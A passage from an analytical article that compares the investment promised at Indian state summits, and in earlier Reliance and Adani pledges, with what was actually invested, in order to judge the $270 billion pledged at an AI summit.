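In Karnataka, companies promised 72 percent more in 2012 than in 2010 but invested only about 10 percent more. Officials have little reason to refuse a pledge. M.B. Patil, the state's industries minister, said Karnataka had signed Rs 2.4 lakh crore of green hydrogen deals in 2022 without the infrastructure to support them, and had since "almost lost" Rs 2 lakh crore of that. When a company offers to sign, he said, "we can't say no". ThePrint reported that in 2020 a state committee approved two projects worth Rs 20,594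 crore from a man who had no funds and was under investigation for alleged tax fraud.

Tamil Nadu's 2019 meet did much better. About four years later, investors had probably put in more than 38 percent of what they promised, because officials couldn't say how much had gone into some of the housing and college projects. T.R.B. Rajaa, industries minister in the government that took over in 2021, gave a lower figure, 33 percent, for the 2015 and 2019 meets combined, according to DT Next's *Only 8.53% of investment promised during EPS foreign tours realised*. But he counted only Rs 2.59 lakh crore of promises, less than the total for 2019 alone, so he must have left many out. He was also answering criticism from the leader of the previous government.

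The 2 percent figure for Gujarat is a poor guide to the final result, because the memorandums were only one to two years old when the state government reported it. Small and medium-sized companies had already invested 27 percent of what they promised, while everyone else had invested less than 0.2 percent, which is unsurprising because refineries and power plants take years to build. *$270 Billion in One Week* (Shankar, 2026), a scorecard of Indian pledges, wrongly gives the 2 percent as the result of all the Vibrant Gujarat summits from 2003 to 2019.

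The 7 percent for renewable energy is a more worrying precedent for Adani and Reliance, because many of those investors had ten years or more to build. Cheaper solar panels can't be the main reason the figure is so low, since 307 of the 559 projects fell through altogether. They may explain some of it, because panel prices fell so much in that time that a company could have built everything it promised for much less money.

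### Counting memorandums or money

State governments usually publish a much higher success rate, based on the number of memorandums. Before the January 2017 summit, Gujarat claimed that companies had completed or were carrying out 66 percent of the 51,738 memorandums from its first seven summits. Companies including Reliance and Adani backed a similar claim about the 2015 summit.

Das and Umarji, in *Gujarat Summit numbers do not add up*, compared these claims with central government data. Companies promised Rs 57.83 lakh crore at three summits between 2011 and 2016, but completed industrial projects in Gujarat worth only Rs 1.16 lakh crore, or 2 percent. They completed projects worth Rs 1.01 lakh crore in Maharashtra, which had no summit of its own. The central data mainly cover manufacturing, so the real share for Gujarat was probably higher than 2 percent, but the data would have to omit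 an enormous amount of investment for the share to be near 66 percent.

Tamil Nadu shows how far the answer depends on the measure. All of these figures are for memorandums the state signed after May 2021.

| Measure | Share | Who gave the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with land or further along, November 2025 | 78% | Industries minister |
| Projects in production or under construction, September 2024 | 60% | Industries minister |
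| Projects in production, September 2024 | 26% | Industries minister |
| Promised money invested, after four and a half years | 8.8% | PMK, an opposition party |

The first figure comes from *78% of Tamil Nadu's ₹11.4 trn MoUs now under implementation* (Jacob 2025), and the last from DT Next's *Anbumani releases document on 'fraudulent tale of 34L jobs'*. The minister and the opposition both had political reasons for choosing their measures, but all four figures could be roughly right, because small projects start quickly and each counts as one memorandum, while a few huge projects account for most of the money.

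Tamil Nadu's new government, elected in 2026, also counts land confirmation as progress. Of the 112 projects it signed between May and November, 83 had reached at least that stage, but only 23 had reached the laying of a foundation stone, according to IANS's *TN signs 112 investment pacts worth Rs 1.15 lakh crore* (2026). By the land measure, TCS's Hyderabad campus is already under way, although TCS has not named a tenant.

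Companies can hold land for years without using it. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), checked four regional offices of Karnataka's industrial land agency. According to its report, *Role of Karnataka Industrial Areas Development Board in facilitating industrial development* (2017), 467 businesses had left 1,113 acres unused beyond the four years they had to start production. These were ordinary land allotments rather than summit pledges, but the same could easily happen to a data centre site.

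The share of pledges dropped also depends on their age. Investors or officials had dropped 41 percent of the Vibrant Gujarat memorandums signed between 2003 and 2013, but only 10 percent of those from 2019, according to figures in Gujarat Samachar. The 2019 group probably looks better mainly because companies had less time to give up. An early count therefore misses slow projects that will finish and includes weak ones that won't. In December 2012, six months after its summit, the Government of Karnataka (2012) reported that projects worth over Rs 1.7 lakh crore were "under various stages of implementation". That was about 25 percent of the money promised, but companies eventually invested 9 percent.

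Slow projects sometimes make a low fulfilment rate look worse than it is. In The Federal's *Vibrant Gujarat summit*, a Gujarat official said companies might have invested less than 10 percent of what they had promised since the summits began, partly because large infrastructure takes so long. The state planned an industrial city at Dholera in 2009, and most of the projects companies signed for that year had not started ten years later. Tata began building a large chip factory there in 2024, but it was a different investor, so the 2009 pledges still failed.

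Some summit totals are implausible from the start. Madhya Pradesh claimed Rs 26.61 lakh crore of proposals at its February 2025 summit. The Sunday Guardian's *Madhya Pradesh lags in converting investment promises* reports that a later Bank of Baroda report, which counted only documented announcements, attributed roughly Rs 85,000 crore to the state, or 3.2 percent of India's total. That implies a national total of about Rs 26.6 lakh crore for the period the bank studied, about the same amount Madhya Pradesh had claimed from one summit.

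### Foxconn and Vedanta

Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, and Vedanta, an Indian mining group, signed memorandums with Gujarat in September 2022 for a $19.5 billion complex to make chips and display panels. Foxconn withdrew ten months later, and the partners never built the complex.

Neither company had the technology to make the chips, so they needed a licence from an established chip maker. They negotiated with STMicroelectronics, a European company, but it refused to take a stake in the project, Shankar writes. The central government had offered to pay half the cost of approved chip plants, and wanted a technology partner with its own money at risk. Foxconn later joined the Indian company HCL in a $433 million chip packaging plant, equal to 2 percent of the original sum. This is a different project in another state, so it shouldn't count as partial delivery.

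Micron, an American chip maker, did much better in Gujarat with its own technology. In June 2023 it announced a $2.75 billion plant to package and test memory chips, with governments paying 70 percent of the cost. The plant began commercial production in February 2026. Micron had first expected to start in late 2024, though Shankar calls the 2026 start "on schedule".

The collapse of the Foxconn venture is a weak precedent for the AdaniConneX and Reliance plans, because neither depends on a licence for secret technology. AdaniConneX already knows how to build data centres, and Reliance can buy working AI servers from Nvidia. The collapse is more useful as a warning about memorandums, because the Foxconn partners had a signed agreement and a supportive state government but no licence for the technology they needed.

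### Saudi Arabia's $100 billion

On a visit to New Delhi in February 2019, Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said he expected investment opportunities in India to exceed $100 billion over the following two years. He did not promise that Saudi Arabia would spend a particular sum, but Indian and Saudi officials later treated the figure as a commitment.

Shankar puts actual Saudi investment at about $10 billion, a tenth of the $100 billion figure, several years after the two-year period ended. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund bought shares in Jio Platforms for $1.5 billion and in Reliance's retail business for $1.3 billion. Reliance used the Jio money mainly to reduce debt, so some of the investment that arrived did not pay for anything new.

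Two large deals account for much of the gap. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, planned to help build a giant refinery on Maharashtra's coast, but local opposition and trouble over land stopped it. Aramco also signed a letter of intent in 2019 to buy 20 percent of Reliance's oil and chemicals business for about $15 billion. Ambani announced that deal at an annual meeting, much as he announced the AI pledge in a speech. The letter did not oblige Aramco to buy, and the companies abandoned the deal in November 2021.

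Adani's $150 billion forecast of spending in related industries looks more like the crown prince's statement than Adani's own $100 billion does.

### What Reliance and Adani promised before

The most relevant precedents are the two groups' own plans.

| Date | Promise | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Adani: up to 5 GW of data centres near Visakhapatnam | 2039 | None open; 400 MW ordered |
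| June 2020 | Adani: 25 GW of renewable power | 2025 | About 17 GW |
| February 2021 | AdaniConneX: 1 GW of data centres | About 2031 | 65 MW open; more than 1,200 MW contracted |
| June 2021 | Reliance: four clean energy factories | 2024 | Solar factory running in 2026; batteries still under construction |
| Early 2024 | Adani: 30 GW of renewable power at Khavda | About 2029 | About 7 GW by the end of 2025 |

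Ambani announced the four factories at Reliance's 2021 annual meeting, as part of a three-year, Rs 75,000 crore plan for new energy. Rs 60,000 crore was for the factories, which would make solar panels, batteries, fuel cells, and electrolysers (machines that split water to produce hydrogen). The other Rs 15,000 crore was for partnerships, technology, and supplies.

Within months, Reliance agreed to buy REC, a maker of advanced solar panels, for $771 million, but its factories took much longer. In 2022 Ambani said the solar factory would start at 10 GW a year in 2024. In 2026 its capacity was still just over 6 GW. It isn't clear how much of the Rs 75,000 crore Reliance has spent, so the factories are a better test of the pledge than the money. They suggest that Reliance was serious but underestimated how long a new industry would take to build.

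In January 2022 Reliance pledged a much larger sum to Gujarat, Rs 5.95 lakh crore, mostly for 100 GW of renewable power and green hydrogen over 10 to 15 years. The state's later list of memorandums, worth Rs 9.45 lakh crore, covers that month, but no sector in it exceeds Rs 2.53 lakh crore, so it very likely omits Reliance's pledge, the largest. The output Reliance expects from its Kutch site would require about 18 GW of solar panels, less than a fifth of the 100 GW.

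Adani's 2019 data centre plan for Visakhapatnam closely resembled its 2026 pledge. Both promised up to 5 GW and renewable power, but the 2019 plan was for one city and spanned 20 years. The planned investment was Rs 70,000 crore, or about $2 million per megawatt at the time, far too little to build data centres of that size. Andhra Pradesh's government changed a few months later, and by 2023 Adani's plan for the city had shrunk to 300 MW. More than seven years after the original plan, AdaniConneX's 400 MW order there gives Adani a customer for 8 percent of the capacity it first proposed.

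AdaniConneX set its 1 GW target in 2021 and has opened 6.5 percent of that capacity in almost six years. It has now sold more than 1 GW, so it could still meet the target, but it would have to build nearly all of the capacity in the four years or so that remain.

Adani's record in renewable power is stronger. Adani Green Energy had about 2.5 GW of operating capacity when it set a target of 25 GW by 2025, and it had reached nearly 70 percent of that target by then.

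Adani has built quickly at Khavda, a vast solar and wind site in the Kutch desert, but its later targets are difficult. It had about 2 GW running there in March 2024 and about 7 GW by the end of 2025, an average of nearly 3 GW a year. To finish 30 GW by the end of 2029, it would have to add almost 6 GW a year after 2025. Transmission capacity out of Khavda would also have to grow fast enough to carry the added power.

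Gautam Adani had also made an earlier $100 billion pledge, in September 2022, to be invested by his group over ten years, with 70 percent for clean energy. The group invested roughly $15 billion in FY25, so it could well meet that total. Because the 2022 pledge covered the whole group, Adani could count the same data centre towards both pledges.

### How far the record applies

A typical summit total includes pledges from thousands of companies, some with no money and no site. Reliance and Adani already own land and power plants, and banks will lend to them. Adani also has customers for nearly a quarter of its 5 GW. The share of their pledges that is actually invested should be higher than the 2 to 14 percent in the lower rows of the summit table.

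Experienced Indian companies can also fail to carry out their plans. In the 2000s Reliance planned huge special economic zones outside Mumbai and Delhi, and gave up on both after years of difficulty acquiring land. Data centres need far less land, and Reliance already owns its Jamnagar site, so this problem is less likely to recur. According to a PMK claim in DT Next's *Share outcomes of previous foreign jaunts*, Tata Power promised Tamil Nadu Rs 70,800 crore in 2024 but had later invested only Rs 3,800 crore, under an agreement from 2022. The plan was meant to take several years, so that 5 percent is an early figure, but it does show that a state can count older investment towards a new pledge.

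Governments cause some of the delay. According to Business Standard, national auditors found in 2015 that one state's clearance authority had deferred 52 proposals worth Rs 2.67 lakh crore without recording why. Ministers are less likely to neglect projects by Reliance or Adani, but they still can't get transmission lines built quickly for either company.

Research has found a higher fulfillment rate for firmer commitments. The economist Abigail Hornstein found in 2017 that companies investing in China fulfilled an average of 59 percent of their pledges within two years, according to Shankar. Those pledges were for contracted amounts, but most of the AI summit money is not under contract, so 59 percent is probably too high for the summit total.

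Shankar predicts that $40 billion to $60 billion of the $270 billion pledged at the AI summit will arrive within five years. Reliance, Adani and Google alone would spend about $143 billion in that time if they spread their pledges evenly, so the forecast equals roughly 30 to 40 percent of that amount. The forecast is believable, but Shankar's method is weak because it applies broad success rates to very different companies.

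Judging by the record of earlier pledges, Reliance and Adani could invest from about a tenth to about two-thirds of the $210 billion by their own deadlines, or $21 billion to $140 billion. They would fall below a tenth only if they built little beyond what they have already started or sold. Two-thirds would match Adani Green's result in 2025, but on a far larger sum. A higher figure is possible, because Reliance spent enormous sums on Jio before Jio had any customers. However, neither group has delivered that much of a plan this size on time outside telecoms, and some of the capacity they do build will probably open well after 2035.
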